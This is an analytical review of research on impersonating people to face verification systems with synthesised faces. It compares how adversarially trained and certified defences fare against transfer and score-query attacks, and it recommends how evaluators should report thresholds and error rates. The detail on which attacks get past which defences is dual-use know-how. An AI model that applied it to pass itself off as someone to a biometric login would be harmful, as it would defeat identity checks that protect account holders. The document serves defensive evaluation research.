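In the transfer version, the attacker submits the same face to the target model. The face counts as a success only if the model accepts it as the target person and a separate classifier detects the chosen attribute. Kim and colleagues tested five attributes (male, female, white, Black and Asian), each time leaving out targets who already had the attribute. A login system checks only the match, so an ASR defined this way can understate how many faces the system would accept. On the surrogate, more than 99.8% of the faces matched their targets for every attribute. When the chosen attribute was Asian, only 83.5% counted as successes, so nearly all of the failures came from the attribute check. The check made almost no difference for white faces, 99.7% of which met both conditions.

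An impostor who only wants to get in also has no reason to choose an attribute that the target lacks. A synthesised face of the same sex as the target would probably pass more often.

### Five defended models at the strict threshold

Four of the models come from RobFR. Each pairs PGD-AT or TRADES with the ArcFace or CosFace loss, and all four use the 50-layer IResNet50 network. The fifth is the certified model from Paik and colleagues, who describe their implementation as a proof of concept. Four of the attack paper's five authors also worked on the certified model, so they were testing their own defence.

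| Model | Strict threshold τ | TAR | Transfer ASR, lowest to highest of five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 0.590 | 38.88% | 0.46–3.95% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 0.484 | 28.47% | 0.15–1.19% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 0.918 | 12.84% | 0.88–12.20% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 0.768 | 51.90% | 0.43–2.18% |
| Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 0.231 | 83.97% | 11.60–39.34% |

The ranges for the certified model and for TRADES with the ArcFace loss overlap slightly, but only because they cover different attributes. For any one attribute, the certified model's ASR was at least three times that of every trained model. With male faces, for example, it was 15.0%, compared with at most 2.6% for the trained models. This ranking holds at the strict threshold but changes at the best-accuracy thresholds.

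None of the five models would meet Frontex's advised limit of 5% on false rejections. If 1,000 customers each submitted a genuine selfie and 1,000 impostors each submitted a synthesised white face, the certified model would admit about 840 customers and 393 impostors. PGD-AT with the CosFace loss would admit about 285 customers and 12 impostors.

TRADES with the ArcFace loss performed worst. It accepted 12.84% of genuine pairs and 12.20% of the synthesised white faces, so it accepted these impostors almost as often as the real person. Its threshold is unusually strict because it places some strangers' faces very close together. To reject all but three of the 3,000 impostor pairs, the largest accepted angle had to be 23°, compared with 77° for the certified model. TRADES with the CosFace loss did much better, with the highest TAR of the trained models and an ASR below 2.2% for every attribute.

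PGD-AT with the CosFace loss, tested with male faces, had the lowest ASR in the table. At 0.15%, it is barely above the 0.1% of ordinary strangers that the same model accepts. Because a FAR measured on LFW is so imprecise, the attack may have done no better here than a zero-effort impostor. Against the certified model, the attack's success rate was at least 116 times the nominal FAR, which is too large a difference for the uncertainty in the threshold to explain.

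### Why white faces may have passed most often

White faces had the highest ASR on all five models. On the certified model, their ASR was 39.3%, compared with 11.6% to 15.3% for the other four attributes. Excluding white faces, no trained model's ASR would exceed 2.6%.

Part of this may come from Kim and colleagues' use of the attribute classifier to choose targets in LFW who were not white. It labelled only 4,286 of the 12,000 photographs in the test pairs as white, or 36%, although they put the white share of LFW at more than 75%. If that share also holds for the test pairs, then at least 4,700 of the 7,714 remaining targets, or about three in five, were white. A synthesised white face would then often have the same skin colour as the person it impersonated, which makes a match easier.

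A test on FairFace, a more diverse dataset, is consistent with this explanation. It used the dataset's own labels instead of the classifier's. Against one undefended model, the transfer ASR for white faces fell from 98.6% on LFW to 47.1% on FairFace, below the 66.9% for male faces. However, the datasets also differ in other ways. Most people in FairFace are not white, and face models trained mainly on white people may handle them differently.

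The researchers also used far more photographs to find the white slice of the embedding space (2.1 million) than the Black slice (157,000) or the Asian one (115,000). An evaluator repeating the test could check the labels by hand and use equal numbers of photographs. Until someone does, the other four attributes are probably a better guide to how the defences compare.

### When the attacker can see the target's scores

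Kim and colleagues also tested a score-query version of the attack. The attacker gets the target model's similarity scores between the target person's photograph and each of 100 prepared faces, then uses them in place of the surrogate's scores when generating the new face. For comparison, the researchers ran ZOO, an older score-query attack that makes small trial changes to the pixels of an existing photograph and uses the returned scores to find which ones help.

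| Attack | What the target returns beforehand | ASR, four trained models | ASR, certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised face, transfer | Nothing | 0.15–12.20% | 11.60–39.34% |
| Synthesised face, score queries | Scores for 100 faces | 0% | 75.65–91.18% |
| ZOO, altered photograph | Scores throughout the attack | 1.60–3.73% | 25.53% |

Among these five models, transfer attacks did better than score-query attacks only against the adversarially trained ones. Using the scores helped the attacker against the certified model, raising the ASR for Asian faces from 15.1% to 78.8%. Against the adversarially trained models, it reduced the ASR to zero for every attribute. Kim and colleagues attribute this to those models scoring faces very differently from the surrogate.

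The transfer results show that the trained models do accept some synthesised faces, so the score-query version's zero success rate against them partly reflects a failure of the attack. An evaluator who tested only that version would have concluded that the models were immune. The zero rate is also below the 0.1% rate for ordinary strangers, but the two are not strictly comparable, because each synthesised face differed from its target in sex or race, and verifiers accept such pairs less often than randomly drawn ones.

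The score-query result is more damaging for the certified model. It shows that for at least three-quarters of the targets, the generator could produce a face with the chosen attribute that the model accepted. The transfer ASR was therefore lower because the surrogate often led the attacker to the wrong face, not because acceptable faces were rare. A better surrogate might close much of that gap without any queries.

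Unlike the synthesised-face attacks, ZOO starts from a photograph of another person, has no attribute requirement, and counts as successful if at least one altered image passes. Kim and colleagues warn that comparing it directly with their own method may be unfair for this reason. They ran ZOO for 20,000 rounds per photograph with 128 trial changes in each, so a full run involves about 2.6 million trials, compared with 100 faces in their own attack.

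ZOO's changes were also large, with an average Euclidean size between 5.77 and 8.96 on the trained models and 6.71 on the certified one. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, sizes of 5.77 and 8.96 are equivalent to changing every value by about 7.6 and 11.8 of the 255 colour steps, respectively. The trained models were trained on changes of up to 8 steps, so these attacks were close to or beyond that limit.

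For the certified model, a change of 6.71 is more than 13 times a Euclidean budget of 0.5. An impostor pair with embeddings at right angles would need an embedding length of about 29 for its certificate to cover a change that large. The ASR of 25.53% is therefore not evidence against the proof, which covers smaller changes.

ZOO had a low ASR on the trained models, but the pixel attack from Zhou, Yin and colleagues succeeded far more often against other adversarially trained models at the same FAR. ZOO's result is therefore not enough to show that the models it was tested on withstand pixel changes in general.

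### Undefended models under the same attack

The appendix's comparison of defences includes no undefended model, but elsewhere in the paper Kim and colleagues attacked two undefended models on LFW with the same surrogate and generator. They set each model's threshold to maximise accuracy, and the models are so accurate that both thresholds were stricter than one in a thousand. Of the 3,000 impostor pairs, one model accepted none and the other accepted two, while a rate of one in a thousand allows three. Loosening the thresholds to that rate could only raise the ASR, so the reported results are a fair lower limit for the ASR at one in a thousand.

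| Model | TAR | Transfer ASR | Score-query ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer | 99.67% | 68.0–98.6% | 73.8–99.9% |
| Undefended residual network | 99.73% | 81.8–99.7% | 78.9–98.9% |
| Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 83.97% | 11.6–39.3% | 75.7–91.2% |

Against transfer attacks, the certified model did far better than either undefended model. With male faces, its ASR was 15.0%, compared with 82.4% and 94.3% for the other two. Most of that advantage disappeared once the attacker could see scores. For Asian faces, the certified model's ASR of 78.8% was higher than the vision transformer's 73.8% and almost the same as the residual network's 78.9%.

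The adversarially trained models also stopped far more transferred faces than the undefended ones, but with a much larger loss in TAR. Moving from the undefended residual network to TRADES with the CosFace loss would cut the ASR for male faces from 94.3% to 0.8%, and the TAR from 99.7% to 51.9%. The undefended models used other architectures and the WebFace12M and WebFace4M collections, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to adversarial training.

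### Other differences between the models

The comparison covers five particular models, which differ in more than the type of defence. Some of these differences probably favoured the certified model, and others the adversarially trained ones.

The most serious difference is in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained their generator on MS1MV3, which was also used to train the certified model, while the adversarially trained models learned from CASIA-WebFace. A generator and a target trained on the same faces may rely on the same details, which would help the attack against the certified model. The surrogate learned from Glint360K, which may share people and photographs with MS1MV3. Zhong and Deng's experiments showed how much difference the training data can make.

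The difference in architecture, by contrast, probably made the test harder for the trained models. Attacks usually transfer better between similar architectures, and the surrogate, a 100-layer residual network, is more like the trained models' 50-layer residual networks than the certified model's custom design. The trained models still accepted fewer faces than the certified model did.

The surrogate also used the ArcFace loss, as did two of the trained models. Those two had a higher ASR than their CosFace counterparts in nine of the ten comparisons (five attributes for each training method). This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer well between models with similar margin losses. But with only one surrogate, it is impossible to tell whether the shared loss caused the difference or the two ArcFace models were easier to fool in general. The certified model's loss is closer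 to CosFace, so it is unlikely to explain that model's higher ASR.

When Kim and colleagues switched to a second generator, the transfer ASR on the undefended vision transformer fell by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the attribute. They attacked the defended models with the first generator only.

Testing matched undefended models would resolve much of this uncertainty. For the adversarially trained models, RobFR already includes undefended versions of IResNet50 with the ArcFace and CosFace losses. An evaluator could check that the training photographs also match, set the undefended models' strict thresholds, and submit the same synthesised faces. If these models also rejected most of the faces, the architecture or the training data would explain much of the robustness that seems to come from adversarial training. For the certified model, the matched undefended model would be the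 same 22-layer network trained on MS1MV3 with the same loss but without the 1-Lipschitz condition.

A white-box version of the attack on each defended model is also missing. The attacker would have the model's weights and a generator built for its embeddings, as Kim and colleagues had for their surrogate. If most of the generated faces passed, the trained models' low transfer ASR would mainly reflect a poor match between surrogate and target, and an impostor with an adversarially trained surrogate might do much better. If few passed, the models would have some real resistance to synthesised faces, though at thresholds that also reject about half or more of their genuine users.

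## Separating the defence from the threshold

At their strict thresholds, the adversarially trained models accepted few synthesised faces but rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. A verifier that rejects everyone would accept no synthesised faces, so before crediting a defence for a low ASR, an evaluator has to check that the model separates attack images from genuine ones rather than rejecting most of both.

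### A verifier that always refuses

If a developer sets τ above 1, no pair can reach it, so the FAR and the ASR of every attack are 0%. No pixel change can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so every impostor pair has an unlimited certified radius. Accuracy on LFW is still 50%, because half of the pairs are impostor pairs, and only the TAR of 0% shows that the verifier is useless.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against spoofed faces and fingerprints, added a rate that addresses this problem. It is the share of attacks accepted plus the share of genuine attempts rejected, which for a face verifier is

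ASR + (1 − TAR)

The Czech standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh reproduces an example from *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024). At one threshold, a system accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine attempts, so the two error rates add up to 65%. At a lower threshold, it accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine attempts, for a sum of 42%. The standard covers attacks presented to a camera or sensor, but the same arithmetic applies to transfer attacks.

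The sum is 100% for a verifier that refuses everyone, accepts everyone, or accepts people at random. A sum near 100% therefore means that the verifier accepts attack images about as often as genuine ones. TRADES with the ArcFace loss had a sum of 99.4% for synthesised white faces at its strict threshold.

Some combined scores penalise refusal too little. In the 2025 competition, Tremoço and colleagues multiplied one minus the equal error rate by one minus the ASR. A verifier that gave every pair the same low similarity score would accept no one. Its equal error rate would be 50% and its impersonation ASR 0%, for a combined score of 50%. The adversarially trained entry had a lower combined score against impersonation, 31%.

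### The same models at their best-accuracy thresholds

Kim and colleagues also measured the transfer attack with each model's threshold τ set for best accuracy. The networks and the attack were the same as at the strict thresholds, so the difference in results comes from τ. The accuracies and average ASRs in the table are new calculations from their figures. Each average gives the five attributes equal weight.

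| Model | TAR | FAR | Accuracy | ASR, lowest to highest | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 84.23% | 7.23% | 88.50% | 9.26–39.65% | 20.0% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 84.03% | 9.67% | 87.18% | 6.91–22.36% | 11.5% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 59.53% | 16.63% | 71.45% | 47.10–82.55% | 60.4% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 88.46% | 8.67% | 89.90% | 4.14–19.66% | 9.4% |
| Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 94.80% | 3.2% | 95.80% | 31.71–67.31% | 42.2% |

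At the strict thresholds, the average ASRs of the trained models were between 0.6% and 3.9%. Lowering the thresholds raised these averages 9- to 20-fold, while the certified model's average only roughly doubled, from 19.3% to 42.2%.

LFW has equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, so accuracy is the average of the share of genuine pairs accepted and the share of impostor pairs rejected:

accuracy = ½ × [ TAR + (1 − FAR) ]

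For TRADES with the ArcFace loss, this is the average of 59.53% and 83.37%, or about 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The model also accepted the synthesised faces slightly more often, on average, than genuine pairs. This model is weak evidence about TRADES, because the same method reached 90% with the CosFace loss and 91% in RobFR's published results. Something probably went wrong in training it, so an evaluator comparing the two training methods should leave it out.

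The ASRs also look different when compared with the FAR column. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) recommends a similar comparison, in which an attack's success rate should be well above the verifier's equal error rate. TRADES with the CosFace loss accepted 9.4% of synthesised faces and 8.67% of ordinary impostor pairs, so synthesising a face gained the attacker little over submitting a stranger's photograph. The gain may be larger than it looks, since the synthesised faces differed from their targets in sex or race.

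A FAR of 8.67% is a serious weakness even without an attack. If ten strangers' photos each had an independent 8.67% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 60% of the time, compared with about 1% at the strict threshold.

The standard's sum allows a rough comparison at both thresholds. The figures below add each model's average ASR to its false rejection rate.

| Model | Sum at strict threshold | Sum at best-accuracy threshold |
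|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 72.1% | 27.5% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 91.0% | 100.9% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 49.1% | 20.9% |
| Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 35.3% | 47.4% |

The two undefended models that Kim and colleagues attacked have sums of 81.1% and 92.3%, at FARs below 0.1%. At the strict threshold, every defended model except TRADES with the ArcFace loss therefore did better than both, even counting its false rejections.

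The certified model has the lowest sum at the strict threshold, but only if an accepted attack and a rejected user count as equally bad. If an accepted attack counts for more than about 1.8 false rejections, TRADES with the CosFace loss ranks higher. The sum also leaves out ordinary impostors, which is why the standard requires evaluators to report the FAR as well. The lowest figure in the table, 20.9%, belongs to a model that accepts one stranger in twelve.

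### Comparing models at nearly equal TAR

Another way to remove the effect of refusal is to compare models at thresholds where they accept about the same share of genuine pairs. The certified model at its strict threshold and the two PGD-AT models at their best-accuracy thresholds all have a TAR of about 84%. TRADES with the CosFace loss has a slightly higher TAR of 88%. Kim and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their results include the figures needed for it.

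| Model | TAR | FAR | Male | Female | White | Black | Asian | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 83.97% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 39.3% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 84.23% | 7.23% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 84.03% | 9.67% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 22.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 88.46% | 8.67% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

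PGD-AT with the ArcFace loss no longer has an overall advantage over the certified model, although its average ASR was less than a tenth of the certified model's at the strict thresholds. It accepted fewer male and female faces than the certified model but more Black and Asian ones, and the averages are almost the same. It also accepted about 72 times as many ordinary impostors.

The two models with the CosFace loss still have a lower ASR than the certified model for every attribute. For TRADES, the advantage is larger than the table shows. To reach a TAR of 88.46%, the certified model would need a threshold below 0.231, and lowering a threshold cannot reduce the ASR. Its average ASR would therefore be at least 19.3%, more than twice the 9.4% for TRADES. Differences in training data and architecture may explain part of this gap.

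Kim and colleagues did not test the certified model at thresholds high enough to reject as many genuine users as the trained models do, but their results at two lower thresholds allow a rough estimate of whether it would then match the trained models' low ASRs. If its scores for genuine pairs follow a bell curve, TARs of 94.80% at τ = 0.165 and 83.97% at τ = 0.231 imply a mean of about 0.335 and a standard deviation of about 0.104. The same calculation gives a curve for the synthesised faces of each attribute, and these curves can be used to estimate the ASR at any TAR.

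| TAR | Trained model at its strict threshold | Its average ASR | Certified model at the same TAR (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.90% | TRADES, CosFace loss | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 38.88% | PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 28.47% | PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 0.6% | 0.6% |

On this estimate, raising the certified model's threshold from 0.231 to about 0.36 would cut its average ASR from 19.3% to 1.4% without retraining. The large difference between the certified and PGD-AT models at the strict threshold could then come entirely from how many genuine pairs each model rejects. Two points per curve are too few to test whether the scores follow bell curves, so someone should repeat the measurement at the higher thresholds, which would need only the existing images and a new τ.

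### Raising the threshold without adversarial training

Kim and colleagues considered a higher threshold as a defence in its own right. The average cosine that their attack can reach, √(k/d) for k prepared faces and embeddings of d dimensions, has to be at least τ. The attacker therefore needs roughly

k ≥ d × τ²

With 512 dimensions, an ideal version of the attack needs 28 faces at a threshold of 0.231 and 82 at 0.4. The attack used 100, so even the higher threshold would not stop the ideal version. A real attack loses some similarity because the surrogate and generator are imperfect, and a higher threshold leaves less room for those errors. Kim and colleagues warn that simply raising the threshold on an existing model rejects too many genuine users to be practical.

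A low ASR that comes from a high threshold may also disappear when the attack improves. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) set an ordinary vision transformer's threshold at an estimated FAR of one in a million. Faces from an earlier attack with 100 score queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with their targets, and only about 0.2% passed. The researchers then reduced the errors at each step of the attack. With at most 100 queries, the improved version succeeded in 32.63% to 89.27% of attempts on open-source models at the same FAR. These attackers could see similarity scores, so the rates do not apply directly to transfer attacks.

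To avoid the losses from raising τ on an existing model, Kim and colleagues trained a prototype from scratch for a higher threshold in their 2025 study. It did not use adversarial training. They changed the ArcFace loss in two ways:

- As well as adding the margin to the angle between an embedding and its own person's direction, the prototype's loss subtracts it from the angle to every other person's direction. With a margin of 29°, a direction 80° away counts as if it were only 51° away, so training pushes the embedding further from it.
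- In each training batch, the program randomly splits the 512 numbers of the embedding into two halves and computes the loss on each half separately. Neither half can rely on the other, which spreads the information about a person's identity more evenly.

The prototype's threshold was around 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for the ordinary models. Kim and colleagues attacked the prototype with score queries and reported match rates, which count every generated face that the verifier accepts as the target, whatever its attributes.

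| Model | Male | Female | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 98.53% | 96.69% | 99.94% | 99.49% | 98.30% |
| Ordinary residual network | 99.62% | 98.55% | 100% | 99.68% | 99.29% |
| Prototype | 6.02% | 3.07% | 15.52% | 4.55% | 2.50% |

This is a reduction of at least 84% for every attribute, but Kim and colleagues do not report the prototype's TAR. The prototype is a far better defence against this attack than any of the adversarially trained models if it accepts 99% of genuine pairs, but the result is much less impressive if it accepts 20%. They also do not state whether the match rates use the strict threshold or the best-accuracy one.

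The prototype was not tested against transfer attacks, so it might be vulnerable to them even with a high TAR. Its unusual loss might make its scores as misleading to an attacker as those of the adversarially trained models, which stopped every face made with score queries but not every transferred face.

The prototype has the same architecture as the ordinary residual network but was trained on different photographs. A model trained on the prototype's photographs with the unmodified ArcFace loss would show how much the new loss contributed.

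### What a test report should state

An evaluator should report the FAR and TAR at the threshold used for the attack, an ASR-against-TAR curve, an interval for each rate, and the same results for a matched undefended model.

The FAR has to be measured on the tested system, with the same preprocessing as the attack images. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods for altering photographs so that face models misidentify the people in them. Ten used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and have a nominal FAR of 1%. The FAR was near 1% on aligned crops, but many of the studies gave the network whole photographs, which raised the FAR to between 2.3% and 5.4%. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

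The true acceptance rate (TAR) is most useful when reported at several false acceptance rates (FARs), because a model may reject few genuine users at one FAR and many at a stricter one. After fine-tuning ArcFace on adversarial examples, Rosberg and colleagues measured false rejections at FARs of one in a thousand, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

An ASR-against-TAR curve extends this to every threshold. The images in a transfer attack do not depend on the target's threshold, so the evaluator can score them and the genuine pairs once, then calculate both rates at each τ. With TAR on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical, a verifier that cannot tell attack images from genuine ones lies on the diagonal. A useful defence has a curve below that of the undefended model. If a defence only shifted or stretched all similarity scores without changing their order, the two curves would be identical,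 even if the thresholds were very different. Marking the point on each curve where the FAR is 0.1% shows the model's TAR and ASR at the strict threshold.

A single difference between two attack success rates can mislead, because it shrinks when both are near 0% or 100%. Parlayıcı and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing an evasion attack's success on whole photographs and on aligned crops. The difference was 2.7 percentage points with a budget of 8 colour steps, 22.2 points with 16 and 5.2 points with 32, while the underlying change in cosine similarity varied only from 0.028 to 0.037. They therefore recommend also reporting the change in cosine similarity, since it does not depend on a threshold.

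Their measure compares two ways of preparing images for one model. Cosine scores from different models are not directly comparable, so to compare defences, the evaluator could report the share of ordinary impostor pairs that score at least as high as each attack image. If only one impostor pair in 10,000 does, the attack is strong on any model, whatever its thresholds.

Papers should also report ASRs separately for each kind of attack. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that detects every attack of nine kinds and none of a tenth. Its average detection rate is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will always get through. The result for white faces in Kim and colleagues' test is a milder case, since an average over five attributes understates the success of an attacker who can choose the most effective one.

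The intervals should include the uncertainty in the threshold, so an evaluator who resamples the people in the test should set τ again on each sample before recalculating the TAR and ASR. When two models are tested on the same attack images, each sample should contain the same images for both, so that the interval describes the difference between the models. A result of zero also needs an interval, because a model that accepts none of 2,659 faces, the number used for the male attribute, could still have a true ASR of about 0.1%, which is as high as the strict FAR.

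A matched undefended model, such as one of RobFR's, would probably accept nearly all genuine pairs at its own strict threshold, so the evaluator should also raise that threshold until the model's TAR matches the defended model's. For TRADES with the CosFace loss, that TAR is 51.9%. If the undefended model's average ASR also fell to about 1%, a higher threshold alone would protect against this attack about as well as adversarial training.

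## Why protection against small changes does not carry over

At its strict threshold, the certified model that Kim and colleagues attacked accepted between 12% and 39% of the synthesised faces, depending on the attribute. This does not contradict its certificate, because certificates and adversarial training both deal with small changes to a given photograph, and a synthesised face is not a changed photograph. That explains why the defences may fail, but not why a face made using one model should pass as the target on another, or why the adversarially trained models rejected most of these faces.

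### Outside every certified radius

Suppose a verifier rejects a stranger's photograph as a match for a target, with a certified radius of 0.5, but accepts a synthesised face as that target. The face must differ from the photograph by at least 0.5, because the certificate guarantees that the verifier rejects any closer image. The same reasoning applies to every other photograph the verifier rejects, so an accepted face lies outside all of their certified radii. Finding such a face therefore doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

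The 1-Lipschitz condition also applies to synthesised faces, since it keeps the embeddings of any two images no farther apart than the images themselves. But images of two different faces can be about 39 apart. At a threshold of 0.231, an impostor's embedding at right angles to the template would need a length of about 169 to have a certified radius that large.

Adversarial training searches only for perturbations within its budget, so it does no more to separate two different-looking people than the ordinary identity classification task already does. Whether an adversarially trained model rejects a synthesised face therefore probably depends on how well it tells people apart in general.

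Protection can fail to carry over even between two kinds of altered photograph. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, retrained five face models on photographs partly covered by adversarial rectangles, a defence other researchers had designed against eyeglass attacks. The retrained VGGFace model recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial stickers or eyeglass frames but was very vulnerable to coloured face masks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against every model except FaceNet, where the defence cut their success from 100% to 24% but helped much less against eyeglasses and stickers. These were evasion attacks on models with a fixed list of 100 people, so the rates themselves do not apply to impersonation attacks on a verifier.

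### Image translation and smoothed classifiers

In *Adversarial Image Translation*, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) compared large changes directly with certified radii. They trained a generator to give the person in a photograph different hair, heavy makeup or eyeglasses so that a face classifier would identify them as another, chosen person. The classifiers could identify either 10 or 100 people. About 90% of the images fooled the classifier used to make them, and 22% to 38% fooled a second classifier with a different architecture.

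Ordinary versions of the same edits cannot account for the transfer. They led the classifiers to name the wrong person in 7% to 27% of cases, but if those errors were spread evenly across the other people in the list, the classifiers would have named the chosen person less than 2% of the time.

Kakizaki and Yoshida then computed certified radii for versions of the classifiers defended by randomised smoothing. Every radius was below 630 on the 255-step colour scale, or about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The sample size explains this limit, because even at the highest noise level they used, 255 colour steps, a unanimous result across 1,000 noisy copies of an image certifies a radius of only about 628.

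The average change for hair colour was 14,739 on the same scale, more than 20 times the ceiling. The averages given for eyeglasses and makeup, about 3.6 million and 461 million, cannot be Euclidean distances, because two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most about 98,900 apart. If these averages are squared distances, the distances are about 1,900 and 21,500, still well above the ceiling.

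Kakizaki and Yoshida add that the certified defence addresses a different threat, so it is not broken. They compared only sizes, so the study does not show how often the smoothed classifiers gave the wrong identity.

### Do separately trained models arrange faces alike?

Most photographs of strangers also lie far outside each other's certified radii, and a verifier still rejects nearly all of them. A transfer attack works only if a face close to the target in the surrogate's embedding space is also close to the target in the verifier's. Kim and colleagues base their method on two conjectures about why this often happens.

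The first conjecture, that faces with a common attribute fill a slice of the embedding space, concerns a single model. Simple geometry gives the expected cosine between a target's embedding and the nearest point in the slice. A random direction in d dimensions has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square averages 1/d. Projecting the direction onto a slice of k dimensions keeps k of the coordinates. The squared cosine between the direction and its nearest point in the slice is the sum of those k squares, which averages k/d. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

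√(k/d) = √(100/512) ≈ 0.44

About 95% of individual directions have a cosine between 0.38 and 0.49. When Kim and colleagues built slices from faces and projected real face embeddings onto them, the cosines were higher than the formula gives. The calculation does not require the target image to show a face. Using score queries, Kim and colleagues generated faces that an undefended residual network matched to pictures of flowers in 58% of attempts.

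A cosine of 0.44 is well above the certified model's strict threshold of 0.231 and below those of all four adversarially trained models, which range from 0.484 to 0.918. But different models' cosines are on different scales, so this comparison does not show that geometry protects the adversarially trained models. For example, if all of a model's embeddings share a common direction, so that two strangers typically score 0.6, a slice that contains this direction has an expected cosine of √(0.6 + 0.4 × 100/512), or about 0.82.

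The attack results confirm that 0.44 is not a useful cut-off. TRADES with the ArcFace loss accepted 60% of the synthesised faces on average at its best-accuracy threshold of 0.785. PGD-AT with the CosFace loss accepted 11.5% at a threshold of 0.260.

The second conjecture is that some sets of faces work like a common set of coordinates for different models. If each of two models' embeddings of these faces are mixed in the same proportions, and a generator turns each mixture into a picture, a third model should accept the two pictures as the same person. Kim and colleagues tried 10,000 random mixtures. The third model accepted nearly all the pairs when the set consisted of faces from an attribute slice, more than half when the faces were chosen at random, and hardly any when the set consisted of images of random pixels.

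All three models in that test were undefended. Both generators also had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, so some of the agreement may come from the generators rather than from how the models arrange faces.

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence, because it used no generator. The researchers took ten face models with various architectures, losses and training photographs and looked for a rotation that would turn one model's embeddings into another's. A rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so a perfect fit would mean that both models give every pair of faces the same cosine. At a FAR of 1%, the average TAR was 96% when both embeddings in a comparison came from the same model. When they came from different models, it was 91% after a rotation and 95% after a linear map, which can also stretch the space.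 *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020) had already found that linear maps largely preserved accuracy among four face models.

The agreement is weaker at a FAR of 0.1%, where mapping still worked well for the most accurate models but less well for simpler ones. All ten models were undefended, so the study does not show whether a certified or adversarially trained model has the same arrangement.

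How much two models agree also depends on the faces. Kim and colleagues altered photographs so that one undefended model would fail to recognise them, then tried the images on another model. With a Euclidean budget of 0.75, the attack succeeded on the first model for 99.8% of images from both LFW and FairFace. On the second model, it succeeded for 87.6% of the LFW images but only 5.3% of the FairFace images. They conclude that the two models represent faces differently for people who are uncommon in the training data. *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization* likewise reports that faces reconstructed by a simple method from one model's embeddings easily fail on a different face system.

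A shared arrangement of embeddings explains the high success rates on undefended models and LFW faces quite well. It may also explain the certified model's results, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how closely that model's embeddings match the surrogate's.

### Why scores helped against only one defence

Seeing the target model's similarity scores helped the attacker against the certified model but reduced the attack success rate to zero against the adversarially trained ones. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that these models' scores mislead the attack.

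The score-query version uses the target model's scores for the prepared faces to mix the surrogate's embeddings of the same faces. This works if the two models give similar scores. The certified model's strict threshold of 0.231 is close to the 0.243 that Kim and colleagues used for the surrogate, which suggests that their scores are on similar scales. The adversarially trained models' thresholds are about two to four times as high. A transfer attack does not use the target's scores, so misleading scores cannot affect it.

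*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a pattern. It considers two networks that produce the same output for every image but represent images internally in different coordinates. An altered image affects both networks identically, but a change made directly to the first network's internal numbers has little effect when copied to the second. If the two networks' representations have 512 dimensions and are related by a random rotation, the copied change typically has about 4% of its original effect and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Experiments on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points showed the same contrast.

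Gupta and colleagues did not study face verifiers, but their distinction fits the two versions of Kim and colleagues' attack. Both versions deliver an image, but the score-query version also transfers numbers from the target's embedding space to the surrogate's, which works only if the two spaces match.

However, a high threshold alone does not show that the scores are misleading. Kim and colleagues' method includes a correction based on the target model's scores for pairs of the prepared faces. This correction would remove most of the distortion if a model only shifted and compressed all its cosines in the same way. Unless Kim and colleagues omitted the correction when they attacked the defended models, those models' scores must also differ from the surrogate's in their pattern.

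If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training protected these models against score queries much as random noise would. Kim and colleagues suggest adding noise to the returned scores, which would remove the advantage that querying scores has over a transfer attack. Making scores less useful in either way does not protect a verifier from an attacker who never queries them.

### Rival explanations

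The score-query attack did worse than the transfer attack on the same model at the same threshold. TRADES with the ArcFace loss accepted 12.2% of the white faces made by the transfer attack, or about 940 out of 7,714, and none of those made by the score-query attack. The adversarially trained models may be bad at telling people apart, as their low TARs suggest. This does not by itself explain the difference between the attacks, but it could contribute, because the scores of a model that separates people badly contain little information about the target.

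Shared training data could also have produced the difference between the two defences, since the certified model learned from MS1MV3, like the generator, and the adversarially trained models from CASIA-WebFace. Two other results from Kim and colleagues make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- The undefended models learned from other collections, yet they accepted at least 68% of the synthesised faces for every attribute.
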